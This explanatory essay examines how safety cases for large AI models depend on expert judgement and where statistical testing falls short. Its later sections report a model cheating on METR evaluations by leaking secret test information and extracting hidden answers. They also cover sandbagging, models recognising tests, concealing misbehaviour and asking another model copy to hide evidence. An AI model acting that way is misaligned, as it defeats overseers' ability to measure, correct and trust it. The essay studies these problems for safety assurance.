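# Expert judgement in safety cases for large machine-learned systems

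## What is a safety case, and why does one for a large neural network depend on judgement?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting are acceptably low. British operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, as do suppliers of military equipment, usually because a regulator or other authority has to decide whether the system may run. Since 2024, AI developers, academics and government institutes have been working out what a safety case for a large neural network would look like. Such a network is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules. Several of the things that older safety cases rely on are missing for a learned system, and expert judgement replaces much of what is missing. Expert judgement is an informed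 person's assessment of a question that the available data and theory do not settle.

### The parts of a safety case

A much-cited definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry's online guidance, gives the definition as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". A safety case must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

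The closing words of that definition limit a safety case to a system in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches this scope for an imaginary AI model. Anyone with a free account can reach the model through the developer's interface, an AI assistant flags suspected abuse to a member of staff, and the case allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompts and add-on software. Once the model's abilities exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The paper also treats the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. That argument has to be about the outcome, so it is not enough to show that the design follows a standard or that the developer ran the best available tests.

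A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or the world that is either true or false. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a case about cyberattacks. Its claims range from broad ones near the top that nobody could prove directly, such as that the model cannot make attackers more capable, to narrow ones near the bottom, such as that the model scored no higher than a junior security professional on a particular set of exercises. A claim at the bottom, which evidence or judgement supports directly, is called a bottom-level claim.

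The argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next. Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two methods, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition breaks a claim into smaller ones that together cover it, as when a developer lists the kinds of cyberattack and argues that each poses no unacceptable risk. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, as when a developer argues that a model is bad at finding flaws in real-world software because it is bad at finding them in an exercise. Decomposition also requires the claim that the list is complete, and substitution requires the claim that the exercise resembles real conditions.

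A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, invalidates a claim or a step of the argument. "Attackers may have better training data than the testers had" is a defeater for any claim based on testers failing to get something dangerous out of a model. ASEMS tells project teams to look for such doubts throughout the system's life and to try to refute their own case. If they find evidence against an argument they had accepted, they should question the whole case and, if the problem is serious, take the system out of service.

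### From rules to cases

British safety law once worked mainly by naming precautions. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996), a lecture by Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, describes how this changed. His first example is Hartley Colliery, where in 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, new legislation required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the escape of toxic substances at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a different kind of rule. British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to write a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and had adequate controls, instead of prescribing a particular precaution.

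Cullen explained that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding, and that history is unlikely to repeat itself exactly. He granted that detailed rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they tend to be rigid, go out of date, cannot cover every contingency, and may weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. The nuclear industry had adopted safety cases earlier, first in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found that economic and technological change, as well as accidents, contributed to the adoption of safety cases.

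None of this shows that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Still, the reasons for moving away from fixed rules apply strongly to AI. A developer of a large model is in the position of the chemical manufacturer, not the mine owner, because nobody yet knows what precaution a rule should require, as one could require a second shaft in a mine.

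### Why explanation and proof fall short

The ASEMS guidance ranks the kinds of argument a safety case can use. It prefers a deductive argument, whose conclusion is already implicit in the evidence, followed by an inductive argument, which is grounded in the evidence but extrapolates beyond it. A "judgmental" argument, which needs expert testimony or an appeal to custom and practice to reach its conclusion, comes last.

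Engineers can build much of the safety case for an aircraft control system from deductive arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they design to a precise specification, work through the possible failures of each component, and support their claims with design verification, records of test coverage and formal proofs. The same input produces the same output, and once the system has been shown to meet fixed requirements, the case mostly remains valid until somebody changes the design.

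A large neural network has no such specification. As Lee and colleagues explain, developers train it on huge, uncurated datasets towards a low-level objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. A tester of a braking controller can look up the correct response to a given pedal pressure, but no document states the correct response to every request for help with a piece of code, and the same code may serve a defender or an attacker. Evaluators therefore often argue that the new system is no worse than the people or software already doing the job, although nobody formally certified those either.

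Without a specification, a reviewer can get only limited help from looking inside the network to see why it behaves as it does. Lee and colleagues write that the internal mechanisms of large networks "are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms". That is stronger than their own scheme requires, because they list mechanistic evidence among the seven families of evidence that a case can draw on. A fair reading is that findings about a network's internals can contribute to a case but fall well short of the component-by-component account that an aircraft engineer can give. Such findings also need supporting evidence. In 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) considered how a case might use interpretability, the study of a network's internals, to detect a model with bad aims. The developer would need evidence that the method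 is accurate, which could come from a red team, a group of people whose task is to defeat the method.

Even with enough computing power, a formal proof needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, and nobody has one for "does not help an amateur attack the electricity grid". The size of the models is a further obstacle. In 2024 AISI noted that some researchers regarded proofs as necessary for a sufficient level of safety, that most developers of the largest models did not use them, and that it was unclear whether they could scale to such models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, included both interpretability and formal certification among their example arguments. They rated the examples for practicality, strength and how well they would extend to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. Two years later Lee and colleagues still count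 formal methods as one of the seven families of evidence, but they describe safety arguments for AI as shifting from deduction towards induction and statistical inference.

A safety case for a large network therefore starts, at best, with what the Ministry classes as inductive argument. Where the tests don't provide enough evidence, it falls back on judgmental argument, which the Ministry ranks lower. There are statistical limits to how much any feasible amount of testing can show.

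### A published template

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows where this happens. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute published it in November 2024. It sets out an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues had set out the alternatives. A developer can argue instead that safeguards would stop a capable model (control), that the model would behave well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for the system (deference). Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of these. The template's structure remains useful, but its remarks on what models could do apply to the models of 2024. For a newer model, a developer would have to establish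 afresh that an inability argument is available at all.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. The first concerns whether the model gives attackers "uplift" in conventional attacks, meaning that it makes them as effective as a more skilled class of attacker. The second concerns novel attacks, which would use AI in ways nobody has yet seen.

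The developer first draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues work through one example in detail. The attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Because the developer cannot reasonably test this on a real power station, it uses two suites of capture-the-flag exercises instead, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities and the other covers exploiting them.

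In the exercises, the model can work alone, work with a person who supplies hints, or help human volunteers attempt the tasks. The developer picks the setups that fit the risk model and compares the results with what attackers of each class would score unaided. The whole branch of the argument depends on results below the apprentice's score.

Developers cannot test a model against novel attacks, because nobody can say what those attacks would be. The template instead uses three pieces of evidence: the developer monitors the system and the wider pattern of threats, has a written procedure for revising the safety case when something new turns up, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues identify two defeaters. Harm might spread faster than the monitoring can catch it, especially if anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. The developer also has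 strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this subclaim has evidence attached to it but no argument. They are right, and the problem is more than notational. Monitoring is evidence that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, whereas the subclaim is about the risk itself. To infer the subclaim from that evidence, somebody has to believe that detection and withdrawal would outpace the damage. Goemans and colleagues record this doubt as a defeater and leave the answer to whoever writes an actual case.

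Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that safety cases for AI focus almost entirely on the moment of deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the aircraft don't crash in tests. They want developers to argue from such decisions too, for example from changes to training that limit what a model learns about weapons. More evidence of this kind would help, but someone would still have to judge how a given change in training affects behaviour that nobody has tested.

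### Where judgement enters

In the template, experts judge whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the tests represent real use, whether the evidence supports the claim, and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

#### Is the list of hazards complete?

The template has side-claims about completeness at almost every level. The developer must have thought of every major kind of risk, every kind of cyberattack, the relevant attackers and targets, and every important way a test could miss an ability. Goemans and colleagues leave several of these claims as assumptions without evidence. They regard one of them as logically true because conventional and novel attacks are opposites and so together cover every attack.

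The definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have described in print but that no attacker has yet used fits neither definition. A developer could fix this by redrafting the definitions, but even this step, which looks like the safest in the argument, needs an expert to check it.

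The template also has deeper gaps. It measures whether a model makes attackers more skilled, but Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a model could let attackers act more often or on a larger scale without making them more skilled. They also suggest that a developer need evaluate only the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a model which cannot support a basic attack is unlikely to support a sophisticated one. This assumes that tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for a model as for people, which is itself a judgement about learned systems. Some methods of attack are state secrets, so the developer may need a government agency to say whether any are missing from the list.

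Clymer and colleagues describe the same problem for the red team that lists the possible routes to harm. The team is unlikely to think of every route, and it will probably not find the best add-on software for a given task. It therefore has to argue that it is good enough compared with the people who would misuse the model. Those people are unknown and will be working in the future, so no experiment can settle the comparison. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

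Under ASEMS, when no evidence can replace an assumption, people with direct knowledge of the subject should review and agree on it early, before anyone reviews the finished report. This makes the judgement visible and makes someone responsible for it, but doesn't ensure that it is right.

#### Do the tests represent real use?

Capture-the-flag exercises are convenient because a computer can check whether the solver has found the string. Real infrastructure is messier, so the developer has to show that failure in the exercises predicts failure in an actual attack, and has to set the pass mark at a score that corresponds to real usefulness. Goemans and colleagues would prefer to set it by giving the same exercises to real non-experts and apprentices, but they warn that volunteers may not have the motives or practical constraints of criminals. The other basis they name for the pass mark is specialists'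 estimates of how well a given class of attacker would do.

Two of their defeaters apply to this step. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to be poor at, and the sum of scores on separate tasks may not capture what the model could do when an attacker combines its abilities. An outside review of the tasks helps with the first concern but less with the second, because the reviewers have no better access to real attacks than the developer has.

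#### Does the evidence support the claim?

Even if the tasks are the right ones, a model may fail them because of how it was tested. Its performance can rise a great deal when someone improves the prompts, gives it tools such as a web browser, or fine-tunes it (trains it further on examples of the task). Under the template's most demanding standard, evaluators repeat such improvements until they see no more accidental failures and the gains become small. The evaluators decide what counts as small. Even after this, a hostile state with a private collection of software flaws might train the model on better examples than the evaluators had. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds as a buffer, but someone still has to choose how large the buffer should be.

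A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues judged that the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of this, but that judgement does not extend to later models. They again propose fine-tuning as a safeguard, because a model that hides an ability should be unable to resist training that draws it out, unless its capabilities increase suddenly. They note that this could fail, for example if the training examples suit the model badly or the training does not carry over to new tasks. Concluding that a model cannot do a task because it failed to do it therefore depends on a theory of how fine-tuning affects hidden abilities, and whether to accept that theory is a matter of scientific opinion.

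The template treats each claim as simply true once it has support. Goemans and colleagues recognise that developers will in practice be more confident in some claims than others, and they suggest attaching probabilities to the claims. Developers then face the separate problem of combining those probabilities into one figure for the whole argument.

#### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

The top claim does not define "unacceptable" with a number. Goemans and colleagues left one out deliberately, arguing that nobody could reliably check a model against a numerical threshold and that tying test scores to one would suggest a precision that did not exist. Other authors give illustrative figures. Buhl and colleagues use a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1 per cent chance, over the whole period of deployment,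 of a catastrophe that might mean thousands of deaths. The two probabilities differ by a factor of ten thousand. They cover different periods and neither is a considered proposal, but the gap suggests how little is settled.

Deciding how much risk the public should bear in return for a model's benefits differs from the other judgements because it is a question of values. A security specialist knows more than most people about the factual question of whether a set of exercises resembles a real attack, but has no special standing on how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues place that question outside their template and presume that somebody else has answered it. In British defence, the safety case must show that the identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If it concludes that a system is not safe enough, ASEMS leaves the decision whether to use the system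 to a named "duty holder". The template specifies no settled equivalent of the duty holder for frontier AI.

AISI expected from the start that safety cases for AI would depend heavily on judgement. In its 2024 statement on safety cases, it left open how much formal structure would suit AI, but wrote that in any event "most crucial details will rest on scientific debate about types and results of experiments". It also described wide disagreement among researchers about whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to contain them, whether people could supervise models more able than themselves with the help of other AI systems, and how likely severe harm was. A developer who asks two qualified experts to vouch for one of the template's side-claims may therefore get opposite answers.

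## How much can testing establish without expert judgement?

When experts disagree about a system, one alternative to relying on their judgement is to run more tests. For simple pass-or-fail trials, elementary statistics gives the number of trials needed to support a claim about reliability. Running that many trials is practical for modest claims but impractical for the strongest ones. The calculation also depends on conditions that large neural networks often don't meet.

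### What a run of clean tests shows

If a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen it pass all n trials can ask how large p could be before that record would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if its probability is below 5 per cent, so the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the largest such p is about 3/n.

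After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. To claim a rate of at most one failure in a million with the same confidence, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.6 million for 99 per cent confidence.

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. If a system's true failure rate were above the limit, at least 95 per cent of such test runs would include a failure. The figure is not the probability that the system being tested is good enough. To calculate that probability, the tester also needs some prior view of how likely the system was to be good enough.

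Automated tests of a language model can reach three million trials if a computer can mark the answers. Other evidence comes in much smaller amounts. If 50 volunteers try to carry out an attack with a model's help and all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is still about 6 per cent. Thresholds for catastrophe are even harder to verify by testing. If each trial is a year of operation, verifying Buhl and colleagues' illustrative figure of one in ten million per year would take thirty million years without a catastrophe.

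### The limits that two papers set out in 1993

Software engineers faced the question of how much testing can establish long before anyone wrote a safety case for a neural network. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, and two papers in 1993 examined whether anyone could show that software met such a target.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

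Butler and Finelli looked at two ways round this. In one, testers repair each fault as they find it, plot the improvement and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli generously assumed that this trend would continue indefinitely. The programmers would still have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of running time.

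The other way is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that seldom has to act. If it receives one input a month and a tester can try ten a second, the test takes 16 days. A flight controller already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing can't go much faster. A popular language model has a similar problem because it has so many users. A service that answers a hundred million requests a day handles three million in about 43 minutes, and at a failure rate of one in a million it fails a hundred times a day.

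Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities that expresses what they believe before seeing the data, and revises it as results come in. They first tried a prior meant to represent ignorance, in which no failure rate is more likely than another. An assessor with this prior who sees a system run for some number of hours without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. The assessor would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of running for another billion.

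They then asked what an assessor must have believed beforehand to conclude, after watching 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their worked examples, the assessor's prior already gave the system a 46 per cent chance of lasting that long. The test raised that figure only to 50 per cent, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

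Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence that might fill the gap left by testing and found each too weak. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so even after ten successes the chance of failure is one in twelve. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Experiments had shown that versions of a program written separately by several teams to avoid shared failures still often fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not enough.

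Regulators had already adapted to the limits of testing. British nuclear guidance of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The civil aviation standard dropped numerical targets for software errors and asked for good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that a later standard, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

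These arguments concern extreme targets. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testing gives accurate predictions for many programs with modest targets, if the tests resemble real use. A developer who only needs to show that an assistant misfiles fewer than one email in 1,000 can do so with very little expert help.

### Combining a prior belief with test results

Aviation authorities do certify flight software, and with few exceptions it has performed well, so their confidence must come from something besides test flights. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an explanation. Checking the design and the code makes certifiers more confident that the software contains no faults at all of the kind that could cause a serious failure. If P is the probability that the software is fault-free, and q is its chance of failing on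 each demand if it is not, then the chance of surviving n demands is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If P is 0.99, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, however long the aircraft stay in service. A conventional test record cannot support a prediction of that length. Rushby and colleagues estimate that an aircraft type makes about 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million to a billion flights over its life. They suggest that certifiers need enough confidence only for the first six months with a small fleet, after which failure-free service supports the next stage. They offer this as a theory of what certifiers do, and propose experiments to check the numbers and to find out whether certifiers agree that it describes their practice.

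To use the formula, an assessor also has to account for q, the failure rate of software that has faults, but few people could defend a detailed prior for it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, avoid the need for one with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the belief they can defend, here the value of P. Of all the complete priors consistent with that belief, they then use the one that gives the worst prediction after the observed test results.

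They prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining belief, 1 − P, on a single failure rate. With a high rate, the system would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and with a tiny one it would be nearly harmless, so the worst rate lies in between, at a little over one failure per n trials.

After n = 1,000 trials without a failure, an assessor with a uniform prior, who initially treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002. Suppose another assessor starts with a belief of 0.9 that the system is fault-free. In the worst case, the remaining 0.1 is all assigned to a failure rate of about 1.04 in 1,000. A system with that rate has about a 35 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 trials, so the clean record reduces the belief in faults from 0.1 to about 0.038. Multiplying 0.038 by the failure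 rate gives a chance of about 4 in 100,000 that the next trial fails. If the starting belief is 0.5, the same steps give about 28 in 100,000.

The table extends the calculation to other starting beliefs. Its last column gives the number of clean trials that an assessor with a uniform prior would need to reach the same figure.

| Belief before the tests | Chance that the next trial fails, after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed from a uniform prior |
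|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 100 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 that the system is fault-free, worst case | 110 in 100,000 | 900 |
| 0.5 that the system is fault-free, worst case | 28 in 100,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.9 that the system is fault-free, worst case | 3.9 in 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.99 that the system is fault-free, worst case | 0.37 in 100,000 | 270,000 |

The test results are the same in every row. An assessor who starts at 0.9 does as well after 1,000 clean trials as one who starts from the uniform prior and sees 25,000. The first assessor's judgement takes the place of the other 24,000 trials, which were never run.

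The method does protect against the serious mistake of choosing initial beliefs that only look pessimistic. Suppose the assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the system is fault-free spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over all possible failure rates. This looks cautious, because a faulty system would then fail half the time on average. After 1,000 clean trials, however, the assessor would put the chance of failure on the next trial at about one in nine million, some 350 times lower than the worst case. A system that failed half the time would have failed almost at once, so the clean record seems to rule out nearly every faulty system. Strigini and Povyakalo call the initial pessimism deceptive for this reason.

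The mathematics does not protect against a value of P that is too high. If the assessor says 0.9 and a better-informed person would have said 0.5, the worst-case risk is seven times what the assessor reports. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues thought expert judgement seemed inevitable here, because so much of the uncertainty concerns the state of people's knowledge. Strigini and Povyakalo would prefer to base P on records, such as how an organisation's earlier products performed or what share of faults its checks usually catch, but they admit that few organisations have such records.

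They are also sceptical of the probabilities experts give unaided. They argue that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A specialist in critical software sees few products and seldom learns the true failure rate of a good one. Careful questioning can bring experts' numbers closer to what they believe, but it cannot supply the missing experience. A mistaken assessment can have grave consequences, even after long and costly checks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

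A single failure also reduces P to zero, and an assessor who has stated no other belief must then assume that the failure rate is very high. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength, since an operator whose supposedly faultless product fails will normally withdraw it and look for the cause. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to records that contain some failures. The assessor has to divide their belief among several ranges of failure rate, which makes the result less sensitive to a single failure but requires more judgements.

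### Can a neural network be "fault-free"?

The idea of fault-freeness came from small, well-understood programs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define a "perfect" system as one that will never fail in a given operating environment, and apply the term to software simple enough for perfection to be possible. Someone who has read every line of a short shutdown program and checked a proof of it may reasonably give it a good chance of being perfect. Nobody can examine a large network that thoroughly. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. They hold that assessors need to understand a critical component almost completely, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning.

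One attempt to rescue the idea redefines it. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, consider networks that classify images, such as those in a vehicle's vision system. They divide a network's error into three parts:

- the Bayes error, which no classifier could avoid, for instance because two people would label the same blurred image differently;
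- the approximation error, which arises because the best network of the chosen design falls short of the best possible classifier;
- the estimation error, which arises because training did not find the best network of that design.

Developers can reduce the last two, so Zhao and colleagues count a network as "possibly perfect" if both might be zero.

This definition is coherent, but it gives up the property that made fault-freeness useful, which is that a fault-free program never fails. A "perfect" classifier still fails at the Bayes error rate. If that rate is one in 100,000, the chance of completing a million trials without failure is about one in 22,000, however sure the assessor is that the classifier is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo's fallback of "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure rate close to zero, works only if the rate is low enough that failure is unlikely over the number of times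 people will use the system.

A general-purpose language model fits the scheme even less well. The calculation by Zhao and colleagues needs a correct answer for every input, and open-ended requests do not have one. The idea of being fault-free makes more sense for narrower claims. Rushby and colleagues count only faults that could cause failures of the severity under consideration. In an inability argument, "fault-free" can mean that no user of the specified kind could get the dangerous capability out of the model, however often they tried. That claim is either true or false, and an expert can attach a probability to it.

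If the developer relies on safeguards instead, fault-freeness would mean that no request gets past them, so P is zero once somebody finds one that does.

The concept still applies to some claims about neural networks, but most of the evidence that would support a high value of P is unavailable. There is no component-by-component proof, and the past record consists of earlier models with different abilities. An expert who puts P at 0.9 for the claim that a large model cannot do something is giving a scientific opinion about that model, without the kind of inspection that supported the same number for a shutdown program.

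### When trials count for less than they seem to

The 3/n rule and the usual forms of conservative inference assume that trials are independent and that they are drawn from the conditions of actual use. Neither assumption is reliable for learned systems.

Test results provide less evidence when the trials are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 harmful requests and has a computer reword each of them 100 times. If the model's response depends mainly on the underlying request, the 3,000 trials carry little more information than 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearer 10 per cent than 0.1 per cent. Somebody has to judge how alike the trials are, because the number of passes does not measure this.

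In 2020 Zhao and colleagues thought that dependence between trials probably had a negligible effect when failures were rare, though they asked for further study. But *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In the alternative it proposes, assessors state how confident they are that the trials are independent or correlated, and then take the worst case that fits those beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the evidence is weak and runs may be correlated, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate. Many successes in a row may mean that the system is good, but they may also mean that it is not quite good enough and that the runs are too similar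 to reveal this.

The match between tests and use matters just as much. A failure rate is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. A model might fail on one in ten requests of some unusual kind and never on anything else. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 of the test questions, the measured failure rate is one in 100,000. If it makes up one in 100 of the requests from real users, the same model's failure rate in service is one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same effect in ordinary software. They reported that an operating system's reliability differed greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one site into a figure for another.

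Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles have tried to deal with this by estimating reliability separately for different conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for learned components such as those that recognise objects on the road, updates the confidence estimate for each situation separately because failure rates may depend on the surroundings. Driving enough miles to show that catastrophes are rare is impractical, so it makes sense to learn more from each mile. However, the approach needs a workable list of situations. For a camera, that list could reasonably include rain, darkness and glare, but nobody has a comparable list for everything people might ask a language model to do.

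A model's average failure rate does not measure the risk from deliberate misuse, because attackers do not pick requests at random. If one wording in ten million defeats the model's safeguards, three million random trials would probably miss it, but once somebody publishes it, attackers can use it every time.

Goemans and colleagues also warn that testers may not have drawn out everything a model can do. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a weak set-up would hold the model back on every attempt. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit on the success rate for that set-up only. Extending the limit to the set-up that a determined user might build requires a judgement about how much room for improvement is left.

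### A measurement that depends on how the testers score cheating

An evaluation published in June 2026 shows how large an effect a single judgement can have. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, set out to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

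GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

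| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

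More trials would narrow the intervals, but the choice of row depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone who wants to know whether the model can write a long program without cheating should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions has some reason to count it as a success, because finding and exploiting a flaw is the skill that worries them. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts also depends partly on the test design.

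METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible approach when a measurement fails, but it is also an expert judgement, and it assumes that this model did not depart sharply from the trend.

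### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change the model's behaviour and is a harder problem than cheating, which at least leaves traces. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, though one run cannot establish a general trend. METR gave no comparable percentage for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it observed substantial situational awareness and saw the model reasoning about the test environment. Researchers who detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning will miss any recognition that the model does not write down.

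The effect of a recognition rate like 20.6 per cent depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised tests at random and behaved well whenever it did, the testers would in effect lose 206 of every 1,000 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.38 per cent. The problem is much worse if the model recognises exactly the tests it would otherwise have failed. This is plausible, because a scenario designed to elicit misbehaviour without endangering anyone is likely to look contrived.

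In an extreme case, a model might misbehave on one real task in 100 but recognise 99 per cent of tests and behave well in all of those. It would then misbehave on about one test in 10,000 and have a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. After such a run, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.3 per cent, less than a third of the true rate. If the model recognised every test, the testers could learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere from any number of clean trials.

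GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents of this inside the company. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that the same monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. The inference is not strong, because catching clumsy concealment shows little about whether monitoring would catch skilful concealment. METR itself says that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, as they might have learned to evade detection. One incident that OpenAI reported already involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

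A clean test record could mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour well. Both explanations predict the same results, so testing leaves an assessor's relative confidence in them unchanged. METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a conventional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

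## How should experts' probabilities be obtained and weighted?

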